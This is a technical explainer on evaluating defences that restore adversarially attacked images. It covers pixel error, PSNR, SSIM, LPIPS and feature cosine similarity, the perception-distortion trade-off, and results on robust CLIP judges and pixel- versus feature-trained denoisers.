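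On clean images the do-nothing restorer has an MSE of zero, so a restorer's error there can be read without a second score.

### Why the lowest error can mean a blurred picture

Several different originals could often have led to the same attacked image. Let the plausible originals be x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and let m = Σ p_k x_k be their average. If the restorer answers with an image a, its expected squared error is

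Σ p_k ‖a − x_k‖² = ‖a − m‖² + Σ p_k ‖m − x_k‖²

The last sum is the same for every answer, so the error is lowest when a = m. A restorer that minimises MSE therefore outputs the average of the plausible originals, weighted by their probabilities, and this average may not look like any of them.

The simplest example is a single pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1, whose original value was either +1 or −1 with equal probability. A restorer that outputs 0 is always off by 1, so its MSE is 1. A restorer that picks +1 or −1 at random is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its MSE is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. Outputting 0 gives half the error, even though the original was never 0. In a photograph, the two values could be the light and dark stripes of a shirt. If the restorer can't work out where each stripe lies, the output with the lowest MSE is plain grey cloth.

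In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) showed that minimising MSE can blur an image. They used pictures made of 100 small squares, most of them handwritten digits and a few of them blank, and added heavy random noise. The restoration with the lowest expected MSE averages the possible originals, so it blurred the digits, which were originally black and white. They also tried returning the single most probable original for each square. This avoided averaging but returned more and more blank squares as the noise increased.

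The amount of blur depends on how much information the restorer has lost. If the attacker's budget is 8/255, every plausible original lies within 8/255 of the attacked image at each pixel, and so does their average. A restorer that used all of this information could blur only very faint detail. Many restorers discard far more than the attacker changed, for example by passing the image through a bottleneck or deleting whole patches, so many more originals fit what remains. A restorer trained to minimise MSE averages over all of them.

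Changing the loss from squared to absolute error, as Liao and colleagues did for their pixel denoisers, makes the best prediction at each pixel the median of the possible original values instead of their average. If the original value is equally likely to be +1 or −1, every prediction from −1 to +1 has the same expected error, so the loss does not favour either possible original over grey.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed *RemedyGS* to protect services that build three-dimensional scenes from users' photographs. The attack adds sharp false texture, which makes the scene model grow until it exhausts the computer's memory. Their restorer removed the texture but could leave regions too blurred for a good reconstruction. They therefore added a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell restored images from clean ones, and trained the restorer to produce images that the discriminator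 would classify as clean.

### The perception-distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli proved that the conflict between low error and realistic output is general. They distinguish distortion, the average difference between restored images and their own originals, from perceptual quality, which depends only on whether the restored images look like real ones. A restorer that ignored its input and returned random real photographs would have perfect perceptual quality and very high distortion. For a given limit D on the average distortion, the best attainable realism is

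P(D) = the minimum of d(p_X, p_X̂) over all restorers with average distortion at most D

Here p_X and p_X̂ are the probability distributions of real and restored images, and d measures the difference between them, which is zero when no observer could tell the two groups apart. The proof shows that P(D) never rises as the permitted distortion increases. For most common choices of d it is also convex, so reducing distortion by a given amount loses more realism when distortion is already low. The result applies whenever the original cannot be determined with certainty from the degraded image. It holds for any measure of distortion, so a better measure can weaken the trade-off but not remove it.

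Blau and Michaeli showed that a restorer can achieve perfect realism with at most twice the minimum MSE, a loss of about 3 dB in PSNR. A restorer that draws its answer at random from the plausible originals, in proportion to their probabilities, has exactly twice the minimum MSE. The true original and the answer are then independent draws from the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is twice the variance, and the minimum MSE is the variance itself. This is why the coin toss in the example above had an MSE of 2 and the average had an MSE of 1.

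*Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the whole curve for squared error, from a result published in 2021:

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

D* is the minimum MSE. P is the permitted gap in realism, measured by the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is roughly how far one distribution has to move to match the other. P* is the gap for the averaging restorer. In the two-value example, D* and P* are both 1, so perfect realism (P = 0) raises the MSE to 2. A compromise is to toss the coin but answer +0.5 or −0.5. The error is then 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, so the MSE is 1.25, which matches the formula for P = 0.5. Restorers of ordinary photographs use similar compromises. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) mentions one that blends images pixel by pixel to balance fidelity against visual quality.

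The trade-off affects comparisons between the restorers described earlier. Training on MSE pushes an autoencoder towards the average of the plausible originals, while DiffPure's random reverse process is designed to produce one realistic sample. DiffPure's PSNR can therefore be up to 3 dB lower even if both methods have the same information about the original and use it equally well.

Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 methods for enlarging photographs. Among the methods nearest to the theoretical limit, those with lower error produced less natural images. Further from the limit, error could fall as naturalness improved. A falling MSE can therefore be a fair guide to visual quality while methods are still poor, but it can mislead as they approach the limit.

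*On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) proves that a restorer can't in general minimise distortion, unnaturalness and classification error all at once, whether the classifier is fixed or the best possible one for the restored images. The restorer with the lowest MSE is therefore not necessarily the best one for the classifier. The theorem concerns degraded signals in general rather than attacks designed to cause errors, and it doesn't give the size of the conflict for any particular defence.

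### Errors that MSE cannot distinguish

MSE depends only on the ℓ2 length of the error vector between the restored image and the original, but a classifier's score can also depend heavily on the vector's direction.

Wang and Bovik illustrate this with a photograph of Einstein that they altered in several ways. Six versions had an MSE between 306 and 313 on the 0-to-255 scale (a PSNR of about 23 dB) but differed obviously in quality. They included a slightly brightened copy, a blurred one and a heavily compressed one. In another test, they added the same constant to every pixel of an image, then repeated this with the sign chosen at random for each pixel. Both versions had an MSE of 400, but the first differed from the original only in brightness, while the second was covered in noise.

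The position of an error has no effect on MSE either. Uniform noise within 8/255 adds up to a total squared error of about 1 over a CIFAR-10 image. A restorer would produce the same total if it changed every value in one 4-by-4 patch by 37 brightness steps and restored the rest of the image perfectly. If the patch contained a bird's head, the damage could matter far more than faint noise over the whole picture. The attacker's budget rules out such a change, but it doesn't limit the restorer.

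Small movements cause the opposite problem, a large error with little visible change. Liu and Wei point out that shifting an image by one pixel can produce a large ℓ2 distance. If the image is black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this gives the worst possible score, an MSE of 1 and a PSNR of 0 dB. The effect is smaller in photographs but still large. Wang and Bovik's slightly shifted photograph of Einstein had an MSE of 871, nearly three times that of the blurred version, with almost no visible loss of quality.

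MSE also mixes the damage, a = R(x) − x, with the surviving attack, s = R(x*) − R(x):

MSE = (1/n) · (‖a‖² + ‖s‖² + 2 Σ a_i s_i)

The last term is the overlap between the damage and the surviving attack, which is close to zero if the two are unrelated. A restorer that leaves the whole attack in place can have the same MSE as one that removes the attack but softens the picture slightly. An experimenter can separate the two parts by also restoring the clean image, with the same random numbers if the restorer uses any, and reporting ‖a‖² and ‖s‖² individually.

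### What SSIM and LPIPS add

Image researchers developed other measures to bring scores closer to human judgement. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small areas of two images instead of single pixels. Wang and colleagues slide a window of 11 by 11 pixels across both images, with more weight on the centre. In each position they compute the mean brightness μ and standard deviation σ of each image, and the covariance σ_xx̂ between them. The local score is a product of three terms, for brightness, contrast and structure:

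SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_x̂ + C₁) / (μ_x² + μ_x̂² + C₁)] · [(2σ_x σ_x̂ + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_x̂² + C₂)] · [(σ_xx̂ + C₃) / (σ_x σ_x̂ + C₃)]

C₁, C₂ and C₃ are small constants that prevent division by numbers near zero. The final SSIM is the average over all windows and equals 1 only for identical images. The structure term is close to the correlation between the two areas, so it stays high when a restorer changes the brightness or contrast but preserves the pattern.

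Wang and colleagues tested SSIM on a photograph of a boat, with every altered version at an MSE of 210. SSIM was 0.99 after a uniform brightening, 0.71 after blurring and 0.69 after JPEG compression. In a more demanding test, they held the MSE at 2,500 and searched for the images with the highest and lowest SSIM. The scores ranged from 0.93 to −0.54, and light and dark were reversed in parts of the lowest-scoring image. SSIM also predicted people's quality ratings for 344 compressed photographs better than PSNR did. However, it scores images with small movements too low. The shifted Einstein had an SSIM of 0.404, compared with 0.641 for the blurred version. Wang and Bovik describe a wavelet-based variant that corrects this.

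The learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, compares images through the features of a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compute it as follows:

1. Pass both images through the same network and record the features at several layers.
2. At each position p in layer l, scale the two feature vectors to length 1, which gives u_lp for one image and v_lp for the other.
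3. Subtract the vectors, multiply each component by a weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average over the N_l positions in each layer and add the layers together.

LPIPS = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p ‖w_l ⊙ (u_lp − v_lp)‖²

The symbol ⊙ means component-wise multiplication. Zhang and colleagues learned the weights w_l from people's judgements of which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. If every weight is 1, the measure reduces to a cosine distance between features.

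SSIM did less well in their tests than in the compression study. Across a wide range of distortions, including the outputs of real restoration methods, ℓ2 distance agreed with people's choices 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%. Features from three standard classifiers, not tuned to the judgements, agreed between 67.0% and 68.9% of the time. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, so the best network closed about half of the gap between SSIM and human agreement. The features they examined most closely were more sensitive to blur than SSIM was, which helps with the averaging problem. They were less sensitive to noise with a regular pattern, which could be a weakness if what remains of the attack after restoration has such a pattern.

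SSIM and LPIPS correct some of the disagreement between MSE and human viewers. However, adversarial examples already look right to people, so a measure that matched human judgement perfectly would rate most attacks as negligible. SSIM comes close to doing this. Liu and Wei's attacked CIFAR-10 images had an average SSIM of 0.965 before any restoration, so a restorer that changed nothing would also score 0.965. LPIPS uses a network, but usually not the model being defended, and its weights are fitted to human judgements instead of correct labels. LPIPS scores should be reported alongside the unrestored image's score, for the same reason as PSNR scores.

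Related work on deepfake defences provides some evidence that visual closeness can miss the property that matters. Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared methods that alter photographs of faces to spoil deepfakes made from them. They measured the change in the deepfake with MSE, SSIM and LPIPS, among other measures, and separately measured whether the person's identity survived. The two kinds of score often led to conflicting conclusions about which method worked.

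### Where pixel error is useful

Computing MSE takes one multiplication and two additions per pixel value, with no settings to tune and no dependence on a particular network. MSE is also smooth, so a developer can easily train a restorer to reduce it. Researchers also use it out of habit. In *Uncertainty-Guided Adverse Weather Restoration via Gated Transformer Network*, Jin, Cui and colleagues (2026) still rank methods for removing rain and snow from photographs by PSNR (a logarithmic form of MSE) and SSIM, which lets them compare their results with earlier ones.

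The figures are reproducible only if researchers state how they computed them. Blau and Michaeli followed the custom in their field of measuring only brightness and ignoring a four-pixel border, which gives different numbers from comparing all three colours over the whole image. The order of averaging also changes the result. If one restored image has an MSE of 0.0001 and another has 0.01, their PSNRs are 40 and 20 dB, which average 30 dB. Averaging the MSEs first gives 23 dB.

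Pixel error is most reliable as a test for severe damage. A PSNR of 15 dB on clean images corresponds to a typical error of about 45 brightness levels on a 0–255 scale. The cause may be a change that is harmless to the classifier, such as a shift in brightness, or a programming mistake, such as swapped colour channels or output on the wrong scale. The developer should therefore look at the restored images before measuring accuracy.

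The ℓ2 distance even allows a limited version of this test in service, where the clean original is unavailable. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≥ ‖x̂ − x*‖₂ − ‖x* − x‖₂

An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74. If the restorer then moves the attacked image by 5, its output must lie at least 3.26 from the original, nearly twice as far as the attacker could have moved it. A small movement by the restorer does not show whether it has removed the attack.

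## Feature cosine similarity as a measure of restoration

Because pixel error takes no account of how much a change matters to a classifier, researchers often compare the features that a network computes from the images. The network that supplies these features is the judge network, written g here, and it may or may not be the classifier under defence. Let u = g_l(x̂) be its feature vector for the restored image at layer l, and v = g_l(x) the vector for the clean original. The feature cosine similarity is

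S = (Σ u_i v_i) / (‖u‖₂ · ‖v‖₂)

S is the cosine of the angle between u and v. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If u′ and v′ are the same vectors scaled to length 1, then

‖u′ − v′‖₂² = 2(1 − S)

Cosine similarity, S, is equivalent to the squared error between two feature vectors scaled to unit length, so it compares only their directions. A score near 1 can make the vectors seem closer than they are, because the distance between the scaled vectors grows with the square root of 1 − S.

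| S | Angle between the vectors | Gap, as a share of their length (equal lengths) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 4% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 14% |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 32% |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 45% |
| 0.50 | 60.0° | 100% |

Some researchers report 1 − S as a distance, but it does not obey the triangle inequality. For three vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, each neighbouring pair is 0.29 apart, while the outer pair is 1 apart, which is more than the sum of the two smaller distances. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) uses √(1 − S), which does obey the inequality.

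### Choices the formula leaves open

Two teams can report different values of S for the same restored images if they use different judge networks or layers. The choice of network matters most. Early layers respond mostly to edges and texture, while later layers respond mostly to larger shapes and objects. A restorer that blurs a dog's fur but keeps its outline may therefore score poorly at an early layer and well at a late one.

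Many layers produce a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image. A researcher can average the grid into a single vector before computing S (pooled features), or compute S at every position and average the results (spatial features). Suppose a layer has two positions, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the restorer swaps the contents of the two regions. The pooled vector is (0.5, 0.5) before and after the swap, so the pooled score is 1. At each position the old and new vectors are at right angles, so the spatial score is 0. LPIPS uses spatial features, while Croce and colleagues use one vector for the whole image.

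Some researchers also centre the features. They compute the average feature vector μ over many clean images and measure the angle between u − μ and v − μ. This can change the score a lot (see the section on baselines below).

### Why features seem the better place to look

A classifier computes its label from its features, so if the judge is the defended classifier and u equals v exactly, the restored image must get the same label as the original, even if their pixels differ. Features should also reveal a faint perturbation better than pixels do, because an attack succeeds by changing what the later layers compute, even when it barely changes the image.

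The guarantee holds only for exact equality, which practical restorers do not achieve. High cosine similarity is a weaker condition, and it is neither sufficient nor necessary for the right label. An example is a classifier with two features that labels an image "cat" if the second feature is positive and "dog" if it is negative.

| Original's features | Restored image's features | S | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
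| (10, 0.1) | (10, −0.1) | 0.9998 | cat, then dog |
| (10, 1) | (1, 10) | 0.20 | cat, then cat |

In the first row, the large first feature, which the classifier does not use, keeps the angle between the vectors at about 1.1°. The second feature changes by only 0.2, or 2% of the vector's length, but it changes sign. In the second row, the vectors are almost 79° apart, but the second feature stays positive and the label stays correct. A developer who chose between these two restorations by cosine similarity would pick the misclassified one.

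No fixed threshold on S solves this problem. The horizontal axis separates the labels, so a restored vector is certain to keep the original's label only if the angle between the two vectors is smaller than the angle between the original and that axis. S must exceed 0.99995 for an original at (10, 0.1), 0.995 for one at (10, 1), and only 0.10 for one at (1, 10). The required score depends on how close the original is to the boundary, which an average of S over a test set does not measure.

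Real classifiers have many more features, which makes it easier for cosine similarity to miss errors. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network has 512 features before a linear final layer that computes ten category scores. The label depends only on the differences between those scores, which involve at most nine independent directions in feature space. Movement in the other 503 or more directions has no effect on the label. Cosine similarity weights all directions equally, but an attacker will choose a direction that affects the label.

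The angle also depends on the scale of each feature, which can be arbitrary. If we multiply the second feature by 100 and divide the classifier's weight for it by 100, the classifier computes the same scores, but the first pair of vectors becomes (10, 10) and (10, −10), and S falls from 0.9998 to 0. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed this kind of rescaling in linear models that learn feature vectors from data. In some of these models the cosine similarities were not unique, and in others they depended on the regularisation, a penalty used in training to keep the model's weights small. The proofs cover only linear models, but Steck and colleagues expect similar unintended effects in deep networks, which are usually trained with several kinds of regularisation.

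### Blindness to length

Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of either vector, so S is exactly 1 even if a restorer shrinks the features from (10, 1) to (1, 0.1). The two-feature classifier above would still output "cat", but with a tenth of the margin. A classifier whose label depends on whether the second feature exceeds 0.5 would output a different label. Such thresholds are common because most final layers add a constant to each category score. CLIP is an exception because its labels depend only on the directions of the vectors.

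The length of an image's feature vector can also carry information about the picture. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2025), Liao, Wu and colleagues studied a method that rates photographs by comparing CLIP's image vector with its text vectors for "a good photo" and "a bad photo". They noticed that photographs of very different quality often received nearly the same cosine score, while badly degraded ones tended to have shorter image vectors. Across four collections of photographs, the cosine score had an average rank correlation of 0.696 with people's ratings. A score based on the sizes of the image features, without using text, had a correlation of 0.500, and combining the two scores gave 0.755.

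This evidence about length is weaker than it appears, because the size-based score first divides the features by their own standard deviation, so doubling every feature leaves it almost unchanged. The score depends more on how unevenly the sizes are spread than on length. Liao, Wu and colleagues also tried the plain ℓ2 length, and its correlation with the ratings was between 0.19 and 0.35 on three of the collections. Length also varied with the subject of the photograph, even at similar quality. That is a smaller problem for restoration, because both vectors come from the same scene. An experimenter can also report the ratio ‖u‖₂/‖v‖₂ beside S.

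### Scores for unrelated images

Unrelated images can have an S far above 0, so S is not a percentage of what two images have in common. Many layers output only zeros and positive numbers, so two of their vectors can never be more than 90° apart. If each feature is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then for two unrelated images the average product of matching features is 1/4 and the average square of a feature is 1/3. With many features, S is therefore about (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75.

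More generally, the vectors of all images may share a large common part. Write each vector as μ + e, where μ is the average over many images and e is the part specific to one image. If the specific parts are at right angles to μ and to one another, two unrelated images score

S₀ = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖e‖²)

When μ is twice as long as e, S₀ is 0.8. Now let c be the cosine between the specific parts of the restored image and its original. If these parts have the same length,

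S = S₀ + (1 − S₀) · c

A raw score as high as 0.9 then corresponds to c = 0.5, meaning that the parts of the vectors that distinguish this picture from any other are 60° apart. Centring the features removes μ, so the cosine similarity measures c directly.

The size of the common part differs between networks, so experimenters have to measure S₀ for each judge and layer. They can do this by averaging S over pairs of different clean photographs. They should also average pairs from the same category separately, because a restorer might replace the dog in the picture with a typical dog. Researchers who compare texts have the same difficulty with vectors that crowd into a few directions, which is called *anisotropy*. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check of whether cosine similarity is reliable for a particular text encoder.

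As with PSNR, judging the restored image also requires the attacked image's score. Suppose attacked images score 0.85 against their originals and restored images score 0.90. The restorer has then recovered 0.05 of the 0.15 lost to the attack, or one third. If the attacked images had scored 0.95, the same 0.90 would mean that the restorer had reduced the similarity.

### Choosing the judge

The defended classifier is the natural choice for computing the features, because the attack was built to change its features. A low score for the attacked image and a high one for the restored image then suggest that the restorer has undone some of that change. But the measure also has every weakness of the classifier. An attacker who can compute the classifier's gradients can search for an image that gets the wrong label while its features stay at a small angle to the original's, as in the first row of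 the two-feature example.

Croce and colleagues measured how easily an attacker can manipulate cosine scores. They used NIGHTS, a dataset of image triplets in which people chose which of two images was more like a reference image. Cosine similarity from an ordinary CLIP encoder agreed with people on 87.2% of the triplets, but agreement fell to 0.0% after an attack on the reference image with a budget of 4/255. Agreement for DINO, an image encoder trained without captions, fell from 90.2% to 1.1%. Training CLIP further on the human choices raised its agreement to 95.4% without an attack, but agreement under attack stayed at 0.0%.

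An attacker may need access only to the encoder. In another test, Croce and colleagues built a filter that gives each image the label of the most similar image in a labelled collection, measured by cosine similarity. With CLIP as the encoder, the filter recognised 91.6% of pornographic images. An attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced this to 4.2% without access to the labelled collection.

Computing the features with an unrelated network avoids shared weaknesses, but a perturbation built against one network may hardly affect another. The attacked image could then score 0.99 before restoration, and a restorer that left the attack in place would also score 0.99. Scoring the unrestored image is a way to check for this problem. If that score is already close to 1, the similarity cannot be used to measure whether the restorer removed the attack.

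Feature similarity scores also depend on which network computes the features. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, make this objection in a neighbouring field, the study of attacks that reconstruct a model's private training images. Researchers there measure how far a reconstructed image lies from the centre of its category in an evaluation network's feature space, and both the space and the centres differ between networks. For one of their own measures, which compares whole collections of images, they follow the common practice of always using the same standard network. This makes scores comparable, but an evaluation network can still be wrong. Wen and colleagues give examples of images that look like random noise but that an evaluation network assigned to the intended category with a confidence above 0.9.

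### Adversarially robust judges

A judge that is harder to fool might be more trustworthy. Croce and colleagues produced such judges by training existing encoders further on adversarial examples with a budget of 4/255. One of their two methods uses category labels. The other uses no labels and reduces

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖₂²

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and φ is the new one. Training pulls the new encoder's features for the worst-case perturbed version of an image towards the original encoder's features for the clean version.

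The robust encoders agreed with people more often than ordinary CLIP did, even without an attack. On NIGHTS, the version trained on labels scored 92.3% without an attack and 81.9% under attack, while the version trained on features scored 90.6% and 74.3%. Protection was much weaker on BAPPS, the collection of distorted image patches behind LPIPS, where the two versions fell from about 74% without an attack to 26.8% and 19.0% under attack. BAPPS is arguably the closer match to restoration, because its distortions include blur, noise and the output of real restoration methods.

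Croce and colleagues then used feature inversion to test what a high score implies about a picture. They started from a grey image with faint noise and changed its pixels over 500 steps to maximise the cosine similarity between its features and those of a real photograph. They did this for 100 photographs with each encoder, and scored the results with all five encoders. The rows below show which encoder was used to optimise the images, and the columns show which one was used to score them.

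| Encoder that guided the search | CLIP | Robust CLIP (labels) | Robust CLIP (features) | DINO | Robust DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Robust CLIP (labels) | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Robust CLIP (features) | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| DINO | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Robust DINO | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The images made with ordinary CLIP look like noise to a person, yet they score 0.99 under CLIP. An image can therefore get a near-perfect score from ordinary CLIP while showing nothing recognisable, at least when it was produced by a search. The robust encoders led to recognisable pictures, with the right subjects, colours and small details such as text. All these searches could change the whole picture freely, so they were far less constrained than an attack with a budget of 8/255.

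In the table, noise scores 0.64 under label-trained robust CLIP, the same as recognisable pictures under ordinary CLIP. Scores from different models are not on a common scale, and the 0.64 for noise is hard to interpret without the average score for unrelated photographs.

Feature similarity measured with a robust model also misses some real differences. When Croce and colleagues repeated the search from different starting points, the resulting images differed mainly in small shifts and left-right flips. Such a flip is harmless in a picture of a dog but may make a road sign point the wrong way.

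Another difficulty with using a robust encoder to judge a restoration defence is that it is trained to be insensitive to small perturbations such as the attack. It should therefore score an attacked image close to its original even before restoration, and even if the defended classifier gets the label wrong. The encoder is better suited to measuring how much a restorer damages the content of a clean image, by comparing R(x) with x. The defended classifier's own features are more informative about how much of the attack survives restoration, measured by comparing R(x*) with R(x), provided that nobody has optimised the images against that comparison.

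### Training on the measure

A restorer's developer may have trained it to raise the judge's score. Cosine similarity is smooth, so 1 − S can be used as a training loss, just like MSE. Each training step then changes the restorer to increase the score. Some of these changes restore content, but others exploit features that respond to patterns no person would notice. In the extreme case, feature inversion with ordinary CLIP, the score reached 0.99 but the content never appeared.

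A trained restorer has less freedom than a search over the pixels of one image. It must use the same parameters for every picture, and developers often add a pixel loss that keeps the output near the original, so it is unlikely to produce pure noise. But the similarity score from the encoder used in training is not independent evidence, because the restorer was trained to raise it. Checking the result requires a second encoder with a separate training history. In the table above, images made with feature-trained robust CLIP score 0.96 with the label-trained version, which began as the same CLIP encoder, but only 0.43 with DINO.

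Super-resolution networks are a practical example. In *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion*, Park, Park and colleagues used one to restore attacked images by enlarging them and then shrinking them back to their original size. Developers commonly train these networks to match the features of VGG, a family of image classifiers, as well as the pixels. Park and colleagues compared restored images with their originals using features from VGG-19. They measured squared differences instead of cosines, but the problem is the same. Super-resolution came closer than diffusion to the original features in the early layers.

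Against an oblivious attack on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 classifier reached 30.70% accuracy after super-resolution alone, compared with 38.37% after a short run of diffusion. Super-resolution's advantage in the early layers may come partly from training on similar features. It probably also reflects some real restoration, because applying super-resolution before diffusion raised accuracy to 49.92%. Repeating the layer comparison with a network unrelated to VGG would help to separate the two explanations.

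Training on the defended classifier's features is easier to justify because those features determine the label. But the same features cannot then serve as an independent test, so the developer has to check the labels.

A restorer steered by similarity while it runs cannot use the clean original as its target. If the target is the incoming image, the restorer can get a perfect score by reproducing the attack. CLIPure-Cos, from Zhang and colleagues, steers towards a fixed phrase, but it is designed to raise its similarity score, so the score rises whether or not the label improves.

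## Why an image can be close in pixels and still misclassified

Pixel error measures the size of the residual perturbation but doesn't capture its direction. In an image with thousands of pixel values, a small error in one direction can affect the classification far more than a large error in another.

### Length and direction in a linear classifier

A linear classifier for images of CIFAR-10 size might multiply each of the 3,072 pixel values by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, add up the results, and return the correct label if the total is positive. Suppose the clean original scores 0.3. An attacker then moves every pixel value by 0.03 against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 3072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. The attacked image scores −0.62 and gets the wrong label.

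If a restorer removes two thirds of this perturbation at every value, an error of 0.01 remains at each one and PSNR rises from 30.5 to 40 dB. The remaining errors all still lower the score, by a total of 3072 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.307. That is slightly more than the original margin of 0.3, so the label is still wrong.

A noisier restorer removes the whole perturbation but adds +0.06 or −0.06 to each value at random. Its PSNR is only 24.4 dB, worse than the attacked image's. But about half of its errors raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The score typically shifts by √3072 × 0.01 × 0.06, or 0.033, so the label is almost certain to be correct.

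| What the classifier receives | Error at each value | PSNR | ℓ2 distance | Change in score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | 0.03, against the weights | 30.5 dB | 1.66 | −0.92 | wrong |
| Two thirds of the attack removed | 0.01, against the weights | 40.0 dB | 0.55 | −0.307 | wrong |
| Attack removed, random errors added | 0.06, random sign | 24.4 dB | 3.33 | typically ±0.033 | correct |

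For weights w and a residual perturbation r, the change in score is

Σ w_i r_i = ‖w‖₂ · ‖r‖₂ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and r. PSNR determines ‖r‖₂ and contains no information about θ. An error that lines up with the weights moves the score about √n times as far as a typical random error of the same length. That factor is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

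A small enough pixel error guarantees the right label. In this example, no error shorter than 0.54 can overcome the margin, so every restored image with a PSNR above 40.2 dB is classified correctly. Below 40.2 dB, the label also depends on the direction of the error. A deep network has no single threshold of this kind, because the margin differs from image to image.

### Two denoisers trained on pixels

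Liao and colleagues gave an early, clear demonstration of the problem on real photographs. They tested the two denoisers described earlier, the autoencoder and the U-Net, with Inception v3 as the classifier. The test set came from 10,000 ImageNet photographs that they had not used in training.

The researchers attacked each photograph with a single step computed on Inception v3 and with four steps computed on a group of three classifiers that included it. They also made a separate set of attacked images using one-step and four-step attacks on Inception v4, which had played no part in the denoisers' training. Each attack used budgets of 4/255 and 16/255. The table gives the pixel loss and Inception v3's accuracy. The paper does not state the scale of the loss, so the loss values can only be compared with one another.

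| Test images | No restorer: loss | Accuracy | Autoencoder: loss | Accuracy | U-Net: loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 76.7% | 0.0360 | 58.3% | 0.0150 | 75.3% |
| Attack on Inception v3, 4/255 | 0.0177 | 14.5% | 0.0359 | 51.4% | 0.0140 | 20.0% |
| Attack on Inception v3, 16/255 | 0.0437 | 14.4% | 0.0360 | 36.7% | 0.0164 | 13.8% |
| Attack on Inception v4, 4/255 | 0.0176 | 61.2% | 0.0360 | 55.9% | 0.0140 | 67.5% |
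| Attack on Inception v4, 16/255 | 0.0451 | 41.0% | 0.0369 | 48.8% | 0.0181 | 55.7% |

The U-Net cut the pixel loss by 62% against the stronger attack on Inception v3, yet accuracy was slightly lower than with no restorer. The autoencoder left more than twice the U-Net's pixel loss, and the classifier labelled 36.7% of the autoencoder's outputs correctly. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the autoencoder raised accuracy from 14.5% to 51.4% even though it doubled the images' distance from the originals.

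The U-Net's results alone show that images closer to their originals can be misclassified more often. Its outputs had a loss of 0.0140 for images attacked at 4/255 and 0.0150 for clean photographs, but accuracy was 20.0% on the attacked images and 75.3% on the clean ones. The error on a clean photograph is only damage done by the U-Net, which mostly leaves the label unchanged, while the error on an attacked photograph also includes whatever remains of a perturbation computed to change the label.

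Pixel loss ranked the two denoisers correctly in three of the five tests. The U-Net had lower loss and higher accuracy on clean photographs and on both sets of images attacked through Inception v4. The perturbations computed on Inception v4 were almost the same size as those computed on Inception v3, but they were less harmful to Inception v3. Without a restorer, accuracy at 16/255 was 41.0% on images attacked through Inception v4 and 14.4% on images attacked through Inception v3. Pixel loss therefore seems a better guide when the remaining error has little to do with the classifier's particular weaknesses.

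### How a small error grows inside the network

To explain the mismatch, Liao and colleagues followed the remaining error through the classifier. For an altered image x_p, they computed the following at each layer l:

E_l(x_p, x) = ‖f_l(x_p) − f_l(x)‖₁ / ‖f_l(x)‖₁

The relative error at a layer is the total change in its features divided by the total size of the original features. The same ratio can be computed for the linear classifier's pixels and score. If the pixel values average 0.5, removing two thirds of the attack leaves an error of 2% at the pixels but 102% at the score. The noisier restorer leaves 12% at the pixels and typically 11% at the score. A deep network has many layers of weighted sums, so a perturbation computed against it can grow repeatedly before it reaches the label.

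The researchers averaged E_l over 30 images attacked with the four-step method at 16/255. They compared the attacked images with the U-Net's outputs and with photographs that had Gaussian noise added. The U-Net removed much of the perturbation at the pixel level, but the remainder grew from layer to layer. By the top layer, it was far larger than the change caused by random noise and close to the change caused by the full attack. The researchers call this growth the "error amplification effect".

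Growth of the error through the layers can be at most part of the explanation. If the classifier were linear and the U-Net had shrunk the perturbation evenly, the top-layer error would have fallen by the same share as the pixel error, but it fell by much less. The U-Net may have removed mainly the parts of the perturbation that have little effect on the classifier, or the upper layers may respond to a weakened attack almost as strongly as to a full one. The averages are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and they come from only 30 images and one kind of attack.

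### Denoisers trained on features

If small pixel errors can become large feature errors, a developer can train the denoiser to reduce the feature errors directly. Liao and colleagues kept the U-Net and its training images but replaced the pixel loss with

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

Here f is the defended classifier, whose parameters stay fixed while the denoiser is trained. The researchers trained one version of the denoiser to match the clean image's features at the last convolutional layer, and another to match its logits, the category scores before the network converts them to probabilities. Neither version needed true labels, because the clean image supplied the target. They also trained a version on the classifier's labelling error, which requires true labels.

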